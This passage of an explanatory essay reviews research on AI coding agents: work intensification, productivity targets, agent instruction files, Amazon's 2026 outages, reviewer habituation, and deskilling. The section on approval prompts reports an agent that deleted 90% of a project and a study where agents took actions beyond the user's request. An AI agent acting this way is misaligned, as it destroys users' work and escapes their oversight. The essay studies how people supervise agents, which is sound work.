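Some programmers recognise this in themselves, even though nobody ordered them to keep going. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, writes that he often has two or three projects running in parallel and that an hour or two of this uses up nearly all his mental energy for the day. In *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026), a researcher reports physical strain and less attention to personal relationships during a self-experiment with sustained agent use.

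Ranganathan and Ye observed and questioned workers at one company, so they can describe how the work grew but not by how much. They described the research as in progress, and they seem to have published no fuller results by early December 2026. Other evidence is mixed. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees, analyzed 9,140 office workers and found that AI users' working days were up to 90 minutes longer from start to finish. But people with long days may be more likely to use AI, and a longer day may include more breaks.

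*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) supports one part of the Berkeley account and casts doubt on another. For the paper, engineers and other technical staff were asked what they had done in the past month only because they had an agent. Of 44 substantive answers, 36% described work in an unfamiliar language, codebase or area, and another 25% described jobs that people would otherwise have put off or handed to someone else. Only one person said the work would have happened anyway, just more slowly. So jobs seem to get broader. But 51% of agent users said agents had reduced their mental load, while 31% said agents had increased it.

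### Why choosing freely doesn't settle the matter

The employees at the Berkeley company were centaurs by Doctorow's rule, since they decided when to use AI and for what. Yet some ended up with the crowded days he associates with reverse centaurs. His explanation requires an employer who sets a quota, and this company didn't set one, at least at first.

Extra work is still a problem when people choose it, because one person's choice makes work for others. Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace. They Sound Hellish* reports that some employees found themselves coaching colleagues on coding or correcting code that those colleagues had produced with AI. If a designer enjoys building a feature over lunch, an engineer who had no choice in the matter may have to spend the afternoon repairing it.

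People also don't choose how their extra work changes expectations. Ye told Counts that "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance", which pushes people to do still more. Amazon's pickers raise the standard for one another in much the same way.

Hiring decisions can turn this expectation into a requirement. At the Berkeley company, employees absorbed work that might otherwise have justified hiring more people. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, likewise found few layoffs but less hiring. Suppose a team of six does the work of eight for a year because its members find their agents exciting, and the company then drops its plan to hire two more people. In the second year, the six can't return to their old hours without missing deadlines, even though no manager has told them to speed up. The employer now sets the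 target that the workers used to set themselves, though it would be hard to say exactly when this changed.

Ranganathan and Ye want companies to agree on limits, such as dealing with AI outputs in batches instead of as they arrive, and pausing before major decisions to hear a counterargument. These limits are sensible for a team to adopt together, but someone who adopts them alone may just look slow.

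### Deadlines, smaller teams and a target of doubling

Amazon engineers told the *New York Times* in 2025 that managers had raised expectations and shortened deadlines over the previous year, according to Jacobs's summary in *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. One engineer said a website feature that used to take a few weeks now often had to be ready within days. Some teams of about a dozen had shrunk by half but still had to deliver as much code. As Doctorow noted, the engineers couldn't meet their output goals without AI. These goals also affected their performance reviews. Some engineers compared the change to what robots had done to work in Amazon's warehouses.

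The accounts come from engineers willing to talk to a newspaper, so they don't show how common such deadlines were. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, did publicly call for faster work to keep competitors from gaining ground. The company also says it intends AI to add to engineers' expertise, not replace it.

Halving a team without reducing its output means each engineer has to produce twice as much. Another company asked for the same increase openly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests per engineer merged into the company's software each month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which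 time the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored.

The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month before the announcement and 44.3 in April 2026. But output barely changed when the target was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of use, AI adoption had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase came at around the same time for everyone, in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI.

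This is almost the reverse of the warehouses, where Sigma's robots made people faster only when the target was also raised. Here, the higher target did little until people used the tool. The announcement still mattered because it set off the wave in which most developers began using Claude Code.

The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They also did not meet it mainly by working longer. They were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues can't be sure how much of the gain AI caused, since developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but productive people may also find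 more uses for AI.

An engineer under pressure to finish a feature in a few days can save time by reading the agent's code less carefully, and customers may suffer as a result. A picker with nine seconds per item doesn't have that option, so she has to move faster, which hurts her back.

### Files written for agents

Programmers also adapt by writing things down for their agents. An agent may not retain what the team told it in earlier sessions, so many teams keep an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent reads at the start of each session.

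In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 open-source projects. The typical file was a few hundred words long. In a sample of 332, about 76% explained how to test the software and 68% described how its parts fit together, but only 15% mentioned security. Teams that care about security may still leave it out, perhaps because experienced colleagues don't need reminding.

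Between 59% and 67% of the files, depending on the tool, changed more than once, often with about a day between edits. Teams mostly added text. The median edit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every tool. One team added an instruction to write tests for every change, and another added the word "run" to a setup command.

Such a file can adapt the AI to the team or the team to the AI, depending on what is in it. The instruction to write tests is the team's own standard, so an agent that follows it adapts to the team. In this case, the workers themselves are aligning the agent, in the ordinary sense of the word. Keeping the file up to date, however, is extra work that the team does for the agent. A new colleague could ask a teammate why the setup command had failed and would remember the answer.

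When a team reorganises its code to suit AI agents, it is more clearly adapting to the tool. In He and colleagues' study, starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. Still, a manager who saw those figures might well want old code rewritten so that agents handle it better. Everyone gains if the new version is also easier for people to read, but if it is easier only for agents, the team has given up some of its own understanding of the code to make the tool more productive.

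The files may not even work. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) describes an ETH Zurich study in which such files tended to make agents less successful at programming tasks and raised the cost of running the agents by over 20%. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 17 real tasks in 288 runs, varying how the agents received such guidance. This made no measurable difference to whether the code was correct, though the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 to 15 percentage points. When the agents failed, they had usually designed a feature badly or connected its parts wrongly, and knowing more about the project wouldn't have helped.

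Both studies judged agents by whether they completed the task, but a team can have other reasons to write a file. If a team wants every date on its website in the same format, an agent could ignore this and still pass the tests. A file that fixed the dates would save reviewers some irritation without improving the agent's score. But a team that keeps lengthening its file in the hope of more correct code may get no benefit from adapting.

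Instructions can also go out of date, and an agent may still rely on them. Old, ordinary documentation contributed to a widely reported failure at Amazon.

### The Amazon outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, many customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts on Amazon's website and shopping app. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Amazon had several serious outages within a week, one lasting six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*.

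Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote to staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently". He made the outages the subject of a weekly operations meeting on 10 March. A briefing note for the meeting, seen by the *Financial Times*, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected a large part of the system. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), it also mentioned new uses of AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

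The *Financial Times* also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off any change they made with AI. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out that Amazon already reviewed code, but that the separate approval for work done with AI was new.

Amazon disputed much of this. It told Rogelberg that it did not require senior sign-off for such changes. In a public statement, Amazon said that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its first claims. It also said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one had involved AI tools "in any way". In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

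According to Fortune, the reference to AI-assisted changes disappeared from the document before the meeting, and the *Financial Times* saw both versions. The deletion alone doesn't show whether someone at Amazon wanted to play down the role of AI or found that the first draft was wrong.

The two sides had already clashed in February. GeekWire reports that Amazon acknowledged a limited disruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025 but blamed an employee's mistake in setting access permissions, not its AI coding tool. Amazon called a claim about a second such incident "entirely false".

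The outages are poor evidence that AI writes bad code, since by Amazon's account AI-written code caused none of them. But Amazon also called the cause of the wiki incident "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept when an agent gave the bad advice. Amazon seems to mean that its systems should have stopped one engineer's error from spreading so far. That is a fair point about the damage, but it doesn't explain the error.

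The wiki incident also shows how adaptation can go wrong. An engineer who opened the old page might have noticed its date or a reference to a system that no longer existed. An agent's summary can leave out such clues. Once engineers ask an agent instead of reading the wiki, someone has to keep every page accurate, because the agent may not recognise an old one.

### How sign-off moves the work to senior engineers

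Other companies may consider a sign-off rule, whether or not Amazon adopted one as reported. If a senior engineer must check the work of five junior colleagues who each make three AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper check takes 20 minutes, as in the earlier example, the 15 checks take five hours. That leaves three hours of an eight-hour day for the senior engineer's own work. If better agents let each junior make six changes a day, the checks would take ten hours. The senior engineer's workload would then depend on how fast the juniors produce changes, which depends largely on the agents.

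Some senior engineers will mind this for reasons other than time. Willison told the *New York Times* that writing code is more enjoyable than reviewing it, and that reviewing is "most of the job" with these tools. Senior engineers also take responsibility for the changes they approve, so a company could blame them after an outage, much as the hospital in Doctorow's example could blame its radiologist.

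A senior engineer might well have caught the mistake in the wiki incident, since someone who had worked on the system for years could have known the page was out of date. This is the best argument for the rule, but it holds only if the senior engineer has time to ask where the advice came from.

Amazon's other measure was narrower. NDTV, citing documents seen by *Business Insider*, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two reviews before deploying it. This takes longer than a single sign-off, but only for systems where a fault could stop people from buying things. The requirement depends on what a change could break, not on whether a junior engineer used AI to write it, so it doesn't encourage anyone to hide their use of AI.

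Amazon hasn't published how much extra reviewing either measure caused. Broader evidence suggests reviewers were already short of time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but firms' software output didn't rise to match. Reviews took longer and received more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

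At the company that set out to double its output, the number of pull requests more than tripled from early 2025 to April 2026, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and the company dealt with this mostly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share checked by a human fell from 89% to 68%.

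## Whether reviewers learn when to trust AI or stop checking

Engineers at the company that set out to double its output may have let more changes through without a human check because they had learned which ones didn't need one, or because they had too many to read.

A reviewer with calibrated trust checks less because the agent has improved, or because she has found it more reliable than she first assumed. A habituated reviewer checks less because nothing has gone wrong for a while. Both approve more changes and put less effort into each, but other situations would separate them:

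| What happens to the agent | Reviewer with calibrated trust | Habituated reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It improves | Checks less | Checks less |
| It stays the same | Stops cutting back once she knows its error rate | Keeps cutting back |
| It gets worse | Checks more | Carries on until something obviously fails |
| It stays weak at one kind of task | Keeps checking that kind closely | Checks everything less |

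Calibrated trust can also vary from one change to the next. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which examines how reviewers judge pull requests written by AI, argues that how much reviewers rely on AI should depend on factors including code quality, the risk of the change and the credibility of the evidence for it. By that standard, a reviewer could approve a spelling correction at a glance and spend an hour on a change to the payment system, even if the same agent wrote both.

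### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews that 400 people gave to pull requests from coding agents between January and July 2025. The agents, which included GitHub Copilot, Devin and Codex, had submitted the pull requests to popular public projects on GitHub. Each person had reviewed at least ten of them.

The researchers compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews to 42.4%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The other reviews contained comments but no verdict. Inline comments, which refer to particular lines of code, fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79.

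In the second half of their reviews, 52% of the reviewers approved more often than in the first half, 28% approved less often and 20% didn't change. Measured this way, the overall approval rate rose by a more modest 6.7 percentage points, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

The median delay before a review grew from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 hours in the second. The delay runs from when the agent opens the pull request until the reviewer responds, so it can include a night's sleep and time spent on other work in the reviewer's queue. A longer delay therefore doesn't mean that people were reading more carefully. Yu and colleagues suspect that queues grew while reviewers spent less time reading, but they had no record of reading time. They conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits the results best.

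### Other explanations for the rise

Reviewers didn't become more lenient towards everyone. Yu and colleagues also collected reviews of human-written changes to the same projects, and the approval rate for those changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Over the same period, the rate for agents' changes rose from 30.7% to about ten points above the human rate. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller, so the rise doesn't seem to be because they were quicker to review.

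The effect of a reviewer's experience is harder to separate from the effect of the date. In a statistical model of each person's reviews, approval was linked to experience and hardly at all to the date. This is evidence against steady improvement in the agents, because the date should have mattered if they were improving. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so experience and date rise together. Half the reviewers had also given 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for telling the two effects apart.

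People who reviewed changes from more than one agent became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by roughly nine or ten points each, so an improvement in one agent probably doesn't explain the trend. But all the main agents received updates during 2025, and they could have improved together. Among all reviewers, only the increase for Copilot was clearly larger than chance would produce.

None of these comparisons measures the quality of the code. Suppose that reviewers at first approved 28 of every 100 changes, and two of the 28 were faulty. If they later approved 42 and three were faulty, the fault rate among approved changes would still be about 7%, and they would have been right to approve more. If eight of the 42 were faulty, the reviewers would have become careless. The approval rates would be the same in both cases. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that better code would make the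 rise rational.

They still favour habituation because of the comments. They think reviewers with calibrated trust would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. This seems too strict, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent also has good reason to spend less time on its work.

A second analysis of the same reviews slightly weakens the case for habituation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, found that the average inline comment was 17.6 words long in the earliest tenth and 17.5 in the latest. The share of comments that asked a question, proposed an action or included code barely changed, from 73% to 71%. So although reviewers wrote fewer comments, the comments stayed about as substantive. Habituation remains possible, because a reviewer who only skims a change can still write a useful comment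 about the faults she notices. The second analysis also found no clear trend in approval of human-written changes, whereas the first had found a fall.

Companies probably couldn't spot habituation early from the wording of comments, because approval rates changed first and the technical detail in comments shifted afterwards. Yu and colleagues say the cleanest test would be to count the defects that surface after a project accepts a change, but their data don't include these defects.

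### Approving everything and interrupting more

Experienced users of Claude Code may supervise it differently rather than less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% by 750 sessions.

That looks like habituation, but users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in only 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

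Following an agent's general direction could be a better way to supervise it than approving every command. Someone who approves every command sees the work in small pieces, and each piece may look harmless. If an agent makes 20 sensible-looking edits to the wrong feature, a user who judges them one at a time is less likely to notice the mistake. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises against rules that would require people to approve every action.

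The agent can also stop and ask the user for input. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users can therefore save some of their attention for points where the agent is unsure, although Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

However, users also interrupt for reasons other than catching errors. Claude itself classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% as cases where the user had received enough help to carry on alone. The study doesn't count the errors that users should have stopped but didn't, so a user could interrupt twice as often as before and still miss most of them.

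Part of the increase may also come from users switching to automatic approval, where they have to interrupt a bad command instead of refusing it before it runs. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input from them. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months of signing up was an unusually heavy user, and people who disliked the tool had probably left by then, so the figures may partly reflect differences between users rather than how individuals learn.

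Evidence from other agents built on Anthropic's models is less reassuring. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. That isn't the pattern one would hope to see if reviewers had learned when to trust AI, although approving each step is less practical when there are many steps, and complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

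Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff because it measured results as well as supervision. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which is the pattern calibrated trust should produce. But Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and the agent's improvement could have merely coincided with the staff becoming less attentive.

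### Approving commands without knowing their effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything automatically. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex responded with a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. The user could approve the script and also choose never to be asked about that editing command again. Someone who chose this to get past one confusing prompt would lose the chance to review later uses of the command.

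Short approval prompts can be just as unhelpful. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the user who approves it also approves whatever the script contains. Restrictive settings can also leave actions unchecked if users switch them off to get a task done. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deleting files so that the agent could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

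These reports describe failures and weaknesses, so they can't show how often users give up on prompts, but usage figures suggest that many do. By Anthropic's count in August 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, the instructions an agent runs on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Some of these users may have had good reason to trust the agent, and others may just have wanted the prompts to stop.

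Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful with those that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action separately. Another first set rules that allowed, forbade or required a prompt for broad kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

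The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Participants had chosen to be asked in 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide on most of the bad actions. They personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. The experiment shows that people can approve bad actions without first seeing hundreds of prompts, but it doesn't show that fewer prompts made them careless, because the groups also differed in other ways.

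### What people do in a hurry

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. Four were undergraduates, four graduate students and four working professionals. Under time pressure, they cared more about finishing than about how the AI had produced the result. "I am more mindless because I just need to get it done," one said.

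Some participants checked less on purpose, and checked important work more closely than minor work, which is close to calibrated trust. Others noticed only later that they had stopped paying attention. One participant said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The interviewers had asked for examples of poor checking, so these accounts show how it happens but not how common it is.

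Reviewers who work faster have less time to check code carefully, even when they stay alert. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites studies suggesting that people should review no more than 200 lines of code an hour. At that pace, the typical pull request at the company that doubled its output would take about 18 minutes to review, up from 10 before pull requests grew longer. Each reviewer also had about twice as many pull requests, so reviewing them all at that pace would have taken roughly three and a half times as long as before.

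In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people trained in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The participants judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again with an AI program's estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI was very accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest.

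The experts did better overall with the AI. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. Because the 7% is a share of all the assisted estimates, including those where the AI was correct, the rate must have been higher when the AI was wrong.

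Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, but it did make the experts rely more on the AI, and when the AI misled them, their estimates were further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on it less. The experiment was small and covered one task, but it suggests that counting errors alone can miss some of the harm that hurrying does.

Hurried people seem to stay with whichever answer came first, their own or the AI's. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which people made their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation. Those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. In other research, people who began with a recommendation were less likely to depart from it under time pressure.

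This complicates Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers record their own decision first, because a hurried reviewer might then ignore good advice as well as bad. The suggestion would also be hard for code reviewers to follow. They usually start with the agent's finished change, so they would have to work out their own solution before reading it, which would take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

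### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment that shows more clearly how checking fails. In the experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic tests in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

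In one task, the agent wrote a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A reviewer could catch this error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but not by rerunning the supplied example.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the required tests. But in 23 cases they checked only in general ways, such as by asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

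When participants missed a defect, they usually felt sure of their work, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Fixing a defect takes time, so this doesn't prove that slower checking would have found more defects.

Experience with AI agents did not seem to help either. People who often gave agents multi-step tasks were no better at fixing the defects than people who rarely did, whereas skilled Python programmers did better than beginners. The experiment had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no evidence that people learn when to distrust agents just by using them.

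Reviewers may learn more from feedback. Halfway through, participants saw the results for their first three solutions. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to go beyond the required tests, but they were better at recognising a defect when they saw evidence of it. Some of the improvement could come from practice, and participants also learned from the results that the tasks contained traps. In ordinary work, a fault may take months to surface, and the person who approved the change may never hear about it.

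Another result fits habituation better. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed one correct task in between. All 11 cases came from six people, so the difference may not hold up in a larger study. If it does, people relaxed too quickly, because one correct task is little evidence that an agent has become reliable.

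### Planting known defects

Researchers have studied reviewers for months without planting defects, and have planted defects during single sessions. Yu and colleagues did the former. Dissanayake and colleagues did the latter, as did Anthropic in its test with dangerous commands. To tell calibrated trust from habituation, a company would need to combine the two methods:

1. Engineers insert known defects into some of the agents' changes at unpredictable times, keeping the difficulty similar from month to month.
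2. Reviewers handle these changes along with their normal work.
3. The engineers record which defects the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before the changes reach customers.
4. The company tracks the share caught over several months, together with the number of real defects that reviewers find.

The share caught isn't enough by itself, because reviewers with calibrated trust may also catch fewer planted defects. The real defects show whether they could afford to check less. In this invented example, the engineers plant 50 defects a month:

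| | January | December, after the agent improves | December, with no improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted defects caught | 40 of 50 (80%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Real defects caught | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| Estimated real defects in total | 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 | 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 | 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 |
| Estimated real defects missed | 4 | 4 | 10 |

In December, reviewers catch half the planted defects whether or not the agent has improved. If it has improved, no more real defects get through than in January, so their lighter checking is reasonable. If it hasn't, two and a half times as many get through. The company could learn more by planting some defects in the kinds of work where the agent often fails, because reviewers who have learned when to trust the agent should keep catching those even if they miss more elsewhere.

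The calculation assumes that real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be false. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. A company that happened to plant harder defects in December would conclude that its reviewers had got worse.

Tests that plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them should include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had removed information. People may be better or worse than AI at noticing missing information, but a software company that planted only wrong lines of code wouldn't find out whether its reviewers notice a missing security check.

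The company would also have to count false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure, because a reviewer who rejected every change would catch every planted defect but be useless. Reviewers who know about the test may concentrate harder than usual, especially if planted defects are much more common than real ones, so they could perform better than they normally do.

A less intrusive method is to have a second person re-examine changes that a reviewer has already approved. Yu and colleagues suggest doing this after one reviewer has approved many changes in a row. This method uses real defects and doesn't deceive anyone, but the second reviewer may miss the same defects as the first, and nobody knows in advance how many there are.

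## Whether workers keep the skills to catch AI mistakes

A reviewer who misses a planted defect may have stopped looking for defects, or may have looked and not recognised it. Suppose three programmers approve a billing program with the same defect. Anna used to find such defects easily, but she has hardly looked for one in two years and has lost the skill. Ben learned to program with a coding agent and never acquired the skill. Carla still has it, but an agent wrote the program and she doesn't know how it handles refunds.

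Anna needs practice, Ben needs teaching and Carla needs time with the code, so a company that sent all three on a refresher course would help only Anna.

### Fewer growths found without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of an endoscopist's quality is the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma, because doctors with a higher share tend to prevent more cancers.

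Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years' experience on average. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies without AI from the three months or so before the system arrived and the three months after:

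- **Before:** adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%)
- **After:** adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%)

Given the number of patients, the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was still below the rate before the system arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. Someone who compared only the days with and without AI after its arrival would have concluded that it raised the detection rate by about three percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier randomised trials exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had already come to rely on it.

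The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier doctors might miss more. But these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies, which increased mainly because Poland suspended its cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed up appointments, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

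The extra appointments went to people on the waiting list, who may have differed from earlier patients. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, so part of the fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

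Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen might search less thoroughly on days when no marks appear. She would have adapted to the AI, but might recover much faster than someone who had forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

### Later studies found no lasting loss

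Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of five millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
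| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may fade once people stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians did not measurably improve with AI, and may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss among them.

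The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at a centre that installed AI in half its endoscopy units. Detection without AI didn't decline, even though the centre was using AI throughout. But doctors can improve a good deal in three years, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That study is a reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't establish that experienced doctors lose the ability to find adenomas.

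### Learning with the answer on hand

Ben's problem is easier to test, because researchers can give everyone something new to learn. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that printed every second while other functions ran. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

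The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, which is finding and explaining faults in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. People without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from fixing them.

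Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
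| Started with questions but ended up delegating everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI, and took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But the groups were very small, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway, and those who kept asking for fixes may already have been struggling.

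Other experiments also suggest that how people use AI matters. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once they had to work alone. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants received feedback meant to help them decide when to let AI do their thinking. On a later test without AI, they did about as well as people who had never had it.

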